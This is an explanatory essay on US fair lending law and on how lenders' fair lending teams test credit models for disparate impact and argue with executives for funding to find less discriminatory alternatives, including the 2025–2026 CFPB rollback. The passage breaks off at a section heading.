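# Emotional and reputational appeals to executives for legally required AI fairness work

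## What fair lending law asks of a lender's models, and who answers for it

US law forbids lenders to discriminate when they grant and price credit, and for decades lenders have made many of those decisions with statistical models. Each regulated lender therefore has a fair lending team, which checks whether its lending decisions and models comply with anti-discrimination law. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this work, and every interviewee at an institution under fair lending law described such a team. The team can measure a problem on its own, but it usually needs money and someone else's consent to fix it.

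Suppose a bank has built a new model to approve home equity loans, which people take out against the value of their house. The fair lending team runs the model on past applications and finds that it would approve 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. The team suspects that another version could narrow the gap and predict defaults about as well. To look for one, the team would have to train many candidate models, which takes analysts and computing time. If it found one, the lending business would have to drop a model it has already paid for. So the head of the team meets with the executive in charge of consumer lending to ask for a budget for the search and a commitment to switch if it turns up a better model.

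The figures are invented, but lenders do reach this point. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax spent several years as the outside monitor of Upstart, a fintech firm that lends with an AI model. It found approval disparities for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that it believed was probably viable and would have caused fewer disparities. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but disagreed with the one about the alternative model, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

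### The two statutes

Two federal laws prohibit lenders from discriminating. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, including loans to small businesses. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, along with the sale and rental of housing.

ECOA originally covered only sex and marital status; Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The current Act, in the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), also protects applicants who live on public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. It binds any "creditor", meaning anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or regularly arranges it for others. *Bulletin 1994-30* (1994), which explained federal agencies' fair lending policy, listed mortgage brokers, finance companies, retailers and card issuers alongside banks and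 credit unions.

The Fair Housing Act's section on lending (United States Code, *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions*, 2023) applies to any business that makes or buys loans for purchasing, building or repairing a home, or loans secured by a home. Its list of protected characteristics overlaps with ECOA's but adds disability and familial status (roughly, having children at home). A mortgage lender must comply with both lists, so the bank in the example can't hold an applicant's marital status (protected by ECOA) or her children (protected by the Fair Housing Act) against her.

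Black and colleagues note that these laws generally don't cover companies that sell credit scores to lenders. The lender that uses a score is responsible for the result.

Hiring is the other main field where firms have a duty like this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, but it almost always waits for an individual to complain. An employer with a biased screening tool may never hear from the agency unless a rejected candidate works out what happened. Financial regulators take complaints too, but they also carry out supervisory examinations, which are routine inspections made whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, so a large bank expects to have to explain its models.

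### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of two ways a lender can break these laws, means deciding about a person on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) manual for its bank examiners, gives the example of a lender that offered a credit card with a $750 limit to applicants aged 21 to 30 and a $1,500 limit to those over 30. If a lender treats two similar applicants differently and can't give a credible reason, the FDIC may conclude that it discriminated, even if it meant no harm.

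Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification. The FDIC's example is a lender that refuses to lend less than $60,000 on single-family houses. The rule applies to everybody, but it disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live.

A disparity alone doesn't prove a violation. Under the FDIC's description of the doctrine, the examiner next asks whether a real, non-speculative business necessity justifies the practice. Cost and profitability can count. Even a justified practice may still be unlawful if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect, which gives a fair lending team grounds to look for a different model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its ECOA regulation in 2026,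 but the doctrine still applies to loans against a home under the Fair Housing Act, as the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out.

In a model, the neutral practice is often a single input. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a case against Earnest, a student loan company whose refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from the college they had attended. That input did not include race, but the office alleged that it penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations and settled.

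### How a review runs

Black and colleagues found that the details of a review vary widely between firms, but the order of work is fairly consistent. Their sample left out smaller institutions, so what follows best describes large lenders.

The team starts by rating the model's risk. The closer a model comes to deciding something about a customer, the higher the rating and the more thorough the testing. A model that approves or prices loans gets the highest rating.

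Then the team goes through the input variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. Part of this is judgment: is the variable itself a protected characteristic, and does it have an intuitive connection with repaying a loan? Part is statistical, since an innocent-looking variable can correlate so strongly with race that it acts as a stand-in. Many firms keep color-coded lists, with red variables barred from models, yellow ones needing more analysis, and green ones having a clear and defensible link to credit. (Age is a special case. ECOA lets a statistically sound scoring system consider it, so long as the system doesn't count old age against an applicant.)

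Earnest's rules for this stage required that its compliance officer receive a written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy. The office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, that the officer never received one.

For high-risk models the team next tests outcomes. The simplest measure is the adverse impact ratio (AIR), a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's approval rate. For the bank's home equity model:

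AIR = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

An AIR of 1 means equal approval rates. At 0.70, the model approves Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants. Teams also use measures such as the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the overall spread of scores.

A ratio by itself can mislead, so teams also ask whether a disparity is statistically and practically significant. Suppose the bank had tested only 50 Black applicants and the model approved 21 of them. Three more approvals would raise the AIR from 0.70 to 0.80, and a difference that small could easily be chance. With several hundred thousand applicants in each group, a gap between approval rates of 60 percent and 59.5 percent would be statistically significant but would matter very little in practice.

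The team also has to know who belongs to which group. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but for most other loans the lender doesn't have that information and has to estimate it. Lenders usually use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which infers a person's probable race from their surname and address. Lenders widely adopted it after the CFPB indicated in a white paper that it was acceptable. Some traits, such as disability, have no comparable method, and one engineer told Black and colleagues that testing at the engineer's firm mostly covered race and sex.

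No regulator has said what AIR is too low, and firms use different standards. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with historical rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. This test is much more lenient than the AIR. The bank's model, with an AIR of 0.70, could pass it without anyone looking for an alternative.

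If the disparity triggers further work, the team searches for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), an alternative model that performs about as well as the original but has a smaller gap between groups. Suppose the bank finds a version that still approves 60 percent of white applicants but approves 48 percent of Black applicants. The AIR rises to 0.80, and 60 more of every thousand Black applicants get a loan.

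How thoroughly a firm searches for a fairer model matters a lot. Most of the practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one input, retrains the model, checks the gap between groups and repeats with the next input. This takes few resources, but several interviewees thought it no longer worked on complex machine-learning models, probably because such a model can recover much of the missing information from the remaining inputs. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models with different design choices and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the original's. Even then, a change that helps one group can hurt another, and one engineer described working across a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups.

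Most of the disagreement about LDAs concerns the phrase "about as well" in the definition. Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, ended at an impasse over how to decide whether an alternative model's performance was comparable. Relman Colfax had recommended a method that allows for uncertainty about how any model will perform in the future, which makes sense, since a small difference in measured accuracy may not hold for next year's borrowers.

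Finally, if the bank wants to launch a model that still shows a disparate impact, the team writes a memo or slide deck justifying it, with the regulator in mind. The document describes the model and its variables, reports performance and test results, and records whether the search found any viable less discriminatory alternatives and why the bank did or didn't use them. The law doesn't require the bank to eliminate every disparity, so the document can be an honest account of a thorough search. It can also be the main thing the firm wanted from the process. One former regulator among the interviewees saw a big difference between firms that want to show they are trying and firms that want to find a better model.

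### Who builds, who checks and who decides

Banks divide the work between a first line, the staff who build and use models, and a second line, the risk and compliance staff who check them. The fair lending team is normally part of the second line.

In many firms a firewall separates the two. Only the second line can see demographic data, because lenders worry that modelers who had it might put race into a model, which would be disparate treatment. At some firms the modelers can't see the test results either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the first line would hear only that it had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Another firm built a tool that lets modelers check for bias without seeing anyone's race, but capped the number of runs, fearing that someone could infer the demographic data by running it 150 times. Some firms are now slowly moving bias testing into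 the first line.

The firewall makes the fair lending team's job expensive. Because the team can't explain a problem to the people who built the model, it has to understand the model well enough to fix it alone. One vendor said this amounts to running two complete modeling teams.

The fair lending team can insist on tests and documentation, keep red-listed variables out of models, and send a model back for changes. It generally can't make the business adopt a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), because its findings count as advice that an executive may decline. It also doesn't usually decide how much accuracy the firm will give up for a smaller gap between groups.

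Fair lending work needs executives to provide staff who can build models as well as test them, demographic data or good estimates of it, computing time, and permission to change the model. Searching through thousands of candidate models takes more computation than dropping variables one by one. An engineer whose firm did search widely said a fixed budget still determined how many alternatives it could try. Without permission to change the model, a firm would spend money documenting a disparity it couldn't reduce.

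### Emotional and reputational appeals

The obvious arguments to make to the executive are legal and financial. The head of the bank's fair lending team can say that examiners will want to know why the bank never looked for an alternative, or that 60 more loans per thousand Black applicants would bring in more interest income. The executive can weigh either argument as a calculation and reply that the chance of a penalty is small, or that the extra loans will default. If the calculation supports that reply, the team head has lost the argument.

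An emotional appeal tries to persuade through feelings such as sympathy, guilt, shame or pride. The team might describe one applicant with a steady income and a leaking roof whom the current model turns down and the alternative would accept. Her story is meant to make the executive care about the AIR, though it adds nothing to the measurement itself.

A reputational appeal is an argument about how the firm or the executive will look to the press, customers, regulators or peers. Here the team might ask how the two approval rates would look in a newspaper. This appeal is closer to the financial one, because a bank can lose customers over bad publicity, but it can also work on an executive who expects no financial loss and just doesn't want to be embarrassed.

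In practice the two often occur together. Three of the 35 people whom Black and colleagues interviewed said they relied on pathos, or persuasion through feeling, to get their organizations to do more than defend themselves on paper. One of them, a lawyer, gave an example of the questions they ask colleagues and decision-makers: "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

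## Why a legal duty does not settle the budget

Federal law forbids a lender to discriminate, the lender employs a team to check that it doesn't, and regulators send examiners to look at the results. Even so, a lawyer at a lender may still have to appeal to executives' emotions, for instance by bringing up someone's grandmother. The legal duty has only partly secured money for fairness work in lending, though fairness staff at companies with no such law tend to assume that one would get their executives to pay. The law gets lenders to set up a team and a review, but the team still has to persuade the business to pay for a better model and to use it.

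### The interviews behind the finding

Most of the evidence for this comes from one interview study. Black and colleagues looked for people who had tested for discrimination, or tried to reduce it, in algorithms used across financial services. They approached more than 100 people, some directly and some through professional networks and referrals, and interviewed 35 from dozens of organizations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 were third parties such as outside vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. A few had worked both as a regulator and as an engineer or vendor.

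The interviews lasted up to an hour and followed a written guide for each role, though interviewers could skip questions or add their own. One researcher coded each transcript and a second checked the interpretations. The researchers didn't calculate how often two coders agreed, because their method treats coding as interpretation rather than measurement.

Recruiting through personal networks makes sense, since compliance staff seldom talk to strangers about their work and earlier AI fairness research mostly had to do without them. But it probably brought in people who care more about the subject than their average colleague does. The researchers say the sample doesn't represent all practitioners. It includes no state regulators, and interviewees may have left things out for legal reasons or to make themselves look good.

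The four groups did not include business executives, which is a bigger problem for the question of budgets. Nearly all of the study's evidence about how executives decide comes from their advisers, some of whom were plainly frustrated.

The evidence on emotional appeals is even thinner. The researchers mention the three interviewees who used pathos (a lawyer, an engineer and a third party) in a single sentence, where they describe pathos as a way to lobby successfully. They quote only the lawyer, and they don't describe a specific occasion, what the executives replied or what the firm did next. They also didn't measure whether the appeals had any effect, so the claim of success is based on the interviewees' own judgment.

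The study can establish only that some fair lending staff make such appeals, and the share who do could be a good deal higher than three in 35. None of the interview guides printed with the paper includes a question about how to persuade executives, so the subject came up only if an interviewee raised it or a follow-up question led there. The 35 also included seven regulators, who had no reason to lobby a lender for a budget.

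If anything, the timing of the interviews strengthens the main finding. Black and colleagues finished collecting data before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its ECOA regulation, so their interviewees had to persuade the business even while federal regulators still pressed lenders on disparate impact.

### Advice that an executive may decline

One engineer described the fair lending team as "a legal advisor". Under that firm's policy, an executive can decide that the alternative isn't worth its cost and launch the original model, but the business then takes on the whole legal risk. Six other interviewees, three of them lawyers, described much the same arrangement.

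According to Black and colleagues, the business weighs the cost of complying against the cost of a possible violation and the profit from going ahead. Take the bank from the home equity example, and suppose that searching for a fairer model and switching to it would cost $1 million. The executive in charge of consumer lending thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a penalty, and that a penalty would come to about $20 million:

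Expected penalty = 2% × $20 million = $400,000

On these (invented) figures, declining is cheaper. The head of the fair lending team can dispute every number, but the decision depends on the executive's estimates.

In the executive's calculation, the extra applicants whom the alternative model would approve count only as interest income or possible defaults. If the bank declines and no regulator ever objects, the decision harms those applicants but not the bank. Someone who wants the executive to consider them for their own sake has to make a different kind of argument, which is presumably why people turn to emotional appeals.

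Still, there is a sensible reason for the arrangement. If the fair lending team could veto any model, it would be making lending decisions without being accountable for the losses. Companies generally treat legal advice the same way, with the lawyer explaining the risk and the manager who runs the business deciding whether to accept it.

### The executive's side

The law allows a business justification for a disparity. According to Black and colleagues, this means under ECOA that the practice has to meet a legitimate business need. An executive who launches a model with an AIR of 0.70 and a good reason for it hasn't necessarily broken the law, so it would be unfair to conclude that executives simply break the law when it is profitable.

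Lenders can have substantial reasons for accepting a disparity. One engineer gave the example of FICO scores, the most widely used credit scores in the United States. Black applicants may have lower scores on average, but a lender that has also observed more defaults in that group can argue that the score measures real risk. A lawyer at a bank thought that nobody expected the bank to lose money to reduce a disparity: "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions."

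Executives also hear from other people whose job is to prevent harm. A bank's model risk staff look after what regulators call safety and soundness, which roughly means that the bank's models work and its loans get repaid. They may resist a less accurate model for reasons that a bank examiner would share. The executive then has to choose between two sets of risk staff who disagree.

The executive also can't easily tell how much fairness work is enough. One lawyer complained that regulators had supplied no metrics and no "concrete, crispy, guidance". An engineer thought that any reasonable testing method would do, since there was no right or wrong answer. Nobody can say whether a bank that has already tested 50 candidate models would be any safer legally if it tested 5,000, and some interviewees were eager for a regulator to name a number.

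These are good arguments, but they don't cover everything a fair lending team might ask for. They work best against switching to an alternative that would cost the bank significant money. They are much weaker against an alternative that performs as well as the original, because a business justification may not protect a bank that passes it over. A bank that hasn't searched for alternatives doesn't know which situation it is in, so the executive has a stronger case for refusing a costly switch than for refusing to pay for the search.

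### What firms do with vague rules

One interviewee who had been both a regulator and an engineer wasn't sure they had ever seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. The firms that Black and colleagues describe differ very widely.

At one of them, an engineer's team took the lack of a prescribed method as permission to build a better one. The firm tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. The legal and compliance staff were happy to approve this approach because it used demographic data only to score the finished models, never as an input. Another engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, and the engineer found this far more effective than removing one input at a time.

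At the other extreme, a lawyer's firm often didn't test models at all, even ones that fair lending law covers. If a model used an ordinary statistical method and ordinary inputs, such as credit history and answers on an application form, the firm was confident that it could justify the model as common practice. The lawyer said the firm didn't test because the law and regulators' expectations were very unclear, and because it didn't know what it would change if a test found a disparity.

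All these firms faced the same federal laws, so much of the difference must have come from inside them. It could reflect their technical skill, their products or their willingness to take legal risks, and the interviews aren't enough to separate these effects. But where a rule leaves so much open, the people arguing inside the firm have a lot of influence over the result.

More precise rules would help in some ways and hurt in others. The CFPB's white paper on estimating race made testing more uniform, but it also gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race directly, even though asking would have produced better data. Black and colleagues also point out that if regulators had issued a list of approved methods, it might have excluded the experiments at the more ambitious firms.

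A legal duty can even make it harder to ask for more. One engineer tried to interest the firm's fair lending team in newer methods, but found its members defensive and insistent that their existing methods were good enough. The engineer thought this was a paradox, because a firm can't improve its procedures while its official position is that "legally, we are doing everything we need to do".

A legal duty may help keep budgets small, because a request for money to improve the search implies that the old search fell short. A lender that has spent years assuring examiners that its search was adequate may not want that implication in an email. A company with no legal duty has no such record to protect. In this case, the compliance side resisted before any executive had turned anything down.

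### Companies with no mandate

Outside fields like lending, responsible AI (RAI) staff do similar work on fairness, safety and related concerns, often without a specific law requiring it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of this work that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give it lower priority than the rest of AI development. RAI staff report that they have too few people and that product teams set their deadlines and budgets. When the work would cost money or delay a launch, leaders push back. Startups find it harder than large companies to devote resources to it.

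The 120 figure counts papers that mention the problem, so it can't be turned into a share of companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews (only two ran controlled experiments), and people in any specialist team tend to think their team deserves more money. The review also shares two authors, Wesley Deng and Solon Barocas, with Black and colleagues' study, so the two works aren't entirely independent. Still, dozens of research groups heard the same complaint over six years, in different countries and from people in different jobs, so it probably has some basis.

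Deng and colleagues list four ways practitioners think they can win support from their teams or leaders: making the work take less effort, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and invoking current and future regulation. The list does not include appeals to conscience. Regulation seems especially effective at companies with established legal and compliance departments. Large lenders have had both the regulation and the departments for decades, so the three interviewees who turned to emotional appeals were adding them to a legal argument that RAI staff elsewhere would want.

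*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an older study, shows in more detail what happens without a mandate. The researchers interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and found three main obstacles.

Product launches came first. Leaders set launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to meet them, so any fix that might cause a delay risked being dropped. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of a launch.

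The benefits were also hard to quantify. Teams worked toward company-wide metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had nothing comparable to offer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. The evidence had to be extremely concrete, and the intern never saw any that was. Fair lending teams can at least report an AIR, but it measures the size of a disparity, not how much reducing that disparity is worth to the bank.

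The last obstacle was constant reorganization. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had no authority to require changes, so they depended on personal relationships with engineers and managers, and each reorganization could break those up.

Some of these people had learned to avoid moral language. One researcher very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because they were loaded, and instead offered to help the teams make a better product. This is nearly the opposite of asking about somebody's grandmother. Moral language may be safer to use at a bank, where a law already makes discrimination a legitimate topic, but neither study compared the two settings.

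Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onward describe more dedicated jobs, more formal policies and more routine fairness testing than earlier studies did. But complaints about staffing, time and money continue in the studies from 2024 and 2025.

### What the mandate changes

Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take fairness work seriously, particularly if it came with fines. Many also hoped it would settle hard questions, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Lending has had this kind of regulation for about fifty years, so it is a reasonable place to check whether these expectations hold.

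A law does get companies to do something. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". A third party who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular bias testing there and didn't expect any until the law required it. A legal mandate also makes the fairness team hard to overlook. When Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI teams, six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. At a large lender, by contrast, the people who build credit models can hardly avoid the fair lending team, because their models have to go through it.

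Their hope for clear standards hasn't come true, since lenders still have no official threshold for the AIR.

The legal mandate hasn't changed who makes the final decision. An executive at a bank can turn down the fair lending team, just as a product manager at a technology company can turn down the ethics team. Refusing is harder at the bank because the executive has to accept a legal risk and somebody will probably have to write down the reasons.

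In *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), Ali proposed formal rules so that ethics workers "don't have to convince people of the value of their ...". Lenders have formal rules, but their staff still have to convince people. However, Ali also wanted ethics staff to have the authority to require fixes before a product's release, and fair lending teams mostly lack that power when it comes to adopting an alternative model. Lending therefore has the procedures without the authority, and its experience suggests that procedures alone are not enough.

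The comparison is imperfect because banks differ from technology companies in many ways besides fair lending law. Banks had risk departments long before anyone worried about AI, and a loan approval is easier to test for bias than a social media feed. A law on its own might also achieve less than it has in lending. Deng and colleagues cite a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or skilled staff to do it. Large lenders seem to do better, possibly because they expect regular examinations.

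### Attention as an explanation

A general theory from management research may help explain why a company would set up a team to find problems and then give so little priority to what it finds. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argued that what a company does depends on what its decision-makers pay attention to, and that the company's own structure largely determines where their attention goes. Ocasio defined attention as noticing, interpreting, and spending time and effort on both issues, such as a disparity in approvals, and "answers", meaning the things the company could do about them.

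According to this argument, people can attend to only a few things at a time, and they act on those. What they attend to depends more on their situation than on what sort of people they are. In a company, the rules, the budget and the division of labor determine who ends up in which situation: which meetings take place, who comes, what is on the agenda and how long they have to discuss it.

Ocasio supported the second step with field experiments in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied littering. People dropped less litter in a clean place than in a dirty one, and even less when the place was clean except for a single piece of litter. When someone working for the researchers littered in a clean place, the people nearby littered less instead of copying. This happens because one visible violation reminds people of a rule they already accept.

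Hardly anyone at a bank would defend discrimination. On Ocasio's account, the belief that discrimination is wrong will affect a decision only if something in the meeting brings it to mind. A fair lending review routinely does, but a budget meeting about next year's loan growth may not, and the executive running it mostly watches loan volumes and losses. Ocasio also expected people in different positions to value the same issue differently, and companies to favor existing routines over new ones, which would count against a new kind of model search.

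Under the theory, staff can also push back. Management scholars use the term "issue selling" for employees' efforts to get senior managers to attend to a concern and fund it. Ocasio counted it among the ways issues gain value inside a firm. The head of the bank's fair lending team is issue selling when asking for a search budget.

The theory fits the technology companies well. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team, saw no need to, and denied that ethical problems had ever come up around a launch. Academics had publicly criticized that part of the company for racial bias several times. In that case, fairness hadn't become part of the director's job, and nobody had weighed it against profit and chosen profit.

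Reorganizations fit the theory less well, because it originally took a company's structure more or less as given. Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Ocasio, acknowledge this in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*. They describe a case study of the telecom company Ericsson, where a large restructuring disrupted channels of communication and people lower in the company revived some of them and created others. Ethics staff who have to rebuild their contacts after every reorganization seem to be doing something similar.

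Ocasio's attention-based view explains only part of what happens at lenders. Fair lending law created a position and a regular procedure for dealing with disparities, and lenders do notice disparities, as Ocasio would expect. But an executive who reads the fair lending team's findings, considers the alternative model and decides to accept the legal risk has paid attention and still refused. Black and colleagues describe a weighing of costs and benefits, and Ocasio offered the theory partly as an alternative to explanations of that kind.

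Ocasio defines attention broadly enough to include how people interpret an issue, so a defender of the theory could answer that an executive whose bonus depends on loan growth will interpret a fairer model as an expense. That may well be true, but once attention covers noticing, interpreting and valuing, it is hard to think of a refusal that would count against the theory. Ocasio claimed only to offer a set of concepts and mechanisms, not a complete theory of how firms behave.

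Even if the theory isn't quite right, it is useful to distinguish an executive who hasn't considered something from one who has considered it and refused. If the executive in charge of consumer lending has never thought about searching for a fairer model, raising the subject in the right meeting, with facts the team already has, may be enough. Joseph and colleagues note that research on the theory has mostly ignored emotion, though one theoretical article in the journal issue they introduce argues that feelings affect how intensely and how long people attend to something. If so, an executive might make a few minutes on the agenda for an applicant's story but not for a ratio.

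If the executive has already considered and rejected an alternative, presenting the same ratio again is unlikely to help. The team has to change what the executive counts as a cost or take the question to someone more senior. It can often find out whether the executive has already rejected an alternative from the memo that justified the last model.

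## Checking how much pressure the law exerts

An executive who accepted the legal risk on the last model relied on an estimate that may now be out of date. The CFPB stopped pursuing disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, while some states began to pursue it more aggressively. The bank's fair lending team therefore needs to know which legal duties the bank has now, who enforces them and how likely anyone is to check before the head of the team appeals to anyone's conscience or reputation.

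Misjudging the legal pressure can make the executive trust the team less on everything else. This could happen if the team warns that CFPB examiners will object to an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70, but the bank's general counsel knows that examiners have stopped asking about it.

### Finding out which duties apply

How much pressure the law exerts depends largely on the product. The bank's home equity model falls under both federal statutes because the borrower's house secures the loan. A similar model for unsecured personal loans would fall under ECOA alone, a difference that has mattered a great deal since July 2026.

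The team then adds the law of each state where the bank lends. Every state except Mississippi has some statute against credit discrimination, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group. These statutes differ in whom they protect, and not all of them clearly cover disparate impact.

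For each duty, the team should ask who can enforce it and whether that enforcer looks for violations without waiting for a complaint. The best evidence is probably in the bank's own files: when examiners last came, which documents they wanted, what they told the bank to fix, and whether their requests have changed since early 2025. Black and colleagues point out that regulators deliberately keep fair lending supervision confidential, so the bank's staff can know much more about it than an outside researcher.

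### Why examinations moved budgets more than lawsuits

The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that regulators' expectations and routine examinations drove their work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said the firm spent more time worrying about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The firm searched for less discriminatory models and documented the searches, and the lawyer thought this was probably more to avoid an unpleasant exam than out of fear of being sued.

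These are people's accounts of their own motives, mostly at large lenders, and the study didn't compare lenders that expect exams with similar lenders that don't. The accounts are still plausible because an exam differs from a lawsuit in several ways that matter to someone setting a budget.

People sue over disparate impact only if they suspect it. An applicant rejected by the home equity model gets a notice with reasons, but she doesn't learn how the model treated other applicants or that the bank could have used a fairer one. An examiner can ask for the test results on every high-risk model, including those nobody has complained about.

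Lawsuits of this kind also seem to be rare. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched legal databases, agency records and the web for American civil actions alleging discrimination by an algorithm. They ended up with 15 across all sectors, some of them complaints to regulators rather than lawsuits. The true number is higher, because legal databases miss many trial-court cases. In one of the 15, mortgage applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union, so lenders do face such claims. Still, an executive could reasonably conclude that a suit over any particular model is unlikely.

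An exam can also have consequences short of a large penalty. Examiners can tell a lender to fix a weakness in its testing, and the matter can go to formal enforcement if the lender doesn't. An executive who doubts that a large penalty will happen may easily picture a list of required fixes.

Timing also affects the pressure. A budget usually covers one year, and an exam due next spring falls within it. The executive who refuses the money will probably still be in the job when the examiners arrive, but a lawsuit may not come until a successor has taken over.

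The effect shows up in the bank's own calculation. In the earlier example, the executive refused to spend $1 million to avoid an expected penalty of $400,000. Suppose the executive also expects an exam, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that examiners who find no record of a search will make the bank review all its lending models again, at a cost of $1.5 million:

Expected cost of refusing = $400,000 + (50% × $1.5 million) = $1.15 million

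Paying for the search now costs less than refusing. If examiners lose interest in disparate impact and the chance of a check falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, the expected cost of refusing drops to $475,000, and refusing is cheaper again. (These figures are also invented.) The expected cost changes only because the chance of a check does, since the statute stays the same.

Exams mostly get firms to do what examiners ask for, which is a drawback for a team that wants to do more than the minimum. The engineer who told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex said this was because firms believed regulators were already satisfied. If no examiner has ever raised disability, a team asking for money to test for disability bias can't honestly say that the next exam requires it.

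### The federal retreat

Before the CFPB changed any rule, it announced in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias, or take action against them, on statistical evidence alone, according to Black and colleagues. A disparity in a model's approvals is statistical evidence, so the memo essentially ended the CFPB's review of disparate impact. The change required no legislation or public comment, which is why the researchers warn that a system built on regulators' discretion can change quickly with the politics.

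On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order can redirect agencies but can't repeal a statute.

The CFPB then rewrote Regulation B, which implements ECOA. It published a proposal in November 2025, received more than 60,000 comments and adopted the rule almost unchanged in April 2026. The rule has been in force since July 21. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. It now states that ECOA does not provide for such a test.

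The new text still prohibits a lender from designing or applying a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race with the intention of helping or hurting a group. The bank's check on input variables therefore still has clear support in federal regulation for every kind of loan, but the search for a less discriminatory model no longer has that support under ECOA.

The CFPB's practice matches the new text of Regulation B. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in its spring 2026 report that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

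The CFPB's reading of ECOA is disputed. The agency mainly argues that the Act has no language about effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the change on similar grounds, arguing that earlier theories of liability often went beyond the Act's clear language. NCLC replies that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic is similar to the wording of Title VII, which the Supreme Court had already read to cover disparate impact when Congress wrote ECOA's protections. Congress also amended ECOA several times afterwards without objecting to the effects test.

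NCLC has a stake in the argument, since its lawyers are helping to challenge the rule. But Black and colleagues also note that courts have consistently found that ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells its clients in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. A borrower can therefore still try to bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but has to persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong.

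Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in federal court in Washington, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB analyzed the costs and benefits inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their suit also challenges the rule's other main changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups.

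Such litigation could take years, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The bank's team can tell the executive that the rule is under challenge, but it would be wrong to say that it is about to be overturned.

The team can also point out that the CFPB still exists. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, three federal judges had ruled against the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding. A later administration could send examiners back to ask about disparate impact, and the bank may still be using a model it launches today. That is a fair reason to keep good records, though a much weaker one than an exam next spring would be.

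### What still binds a lender

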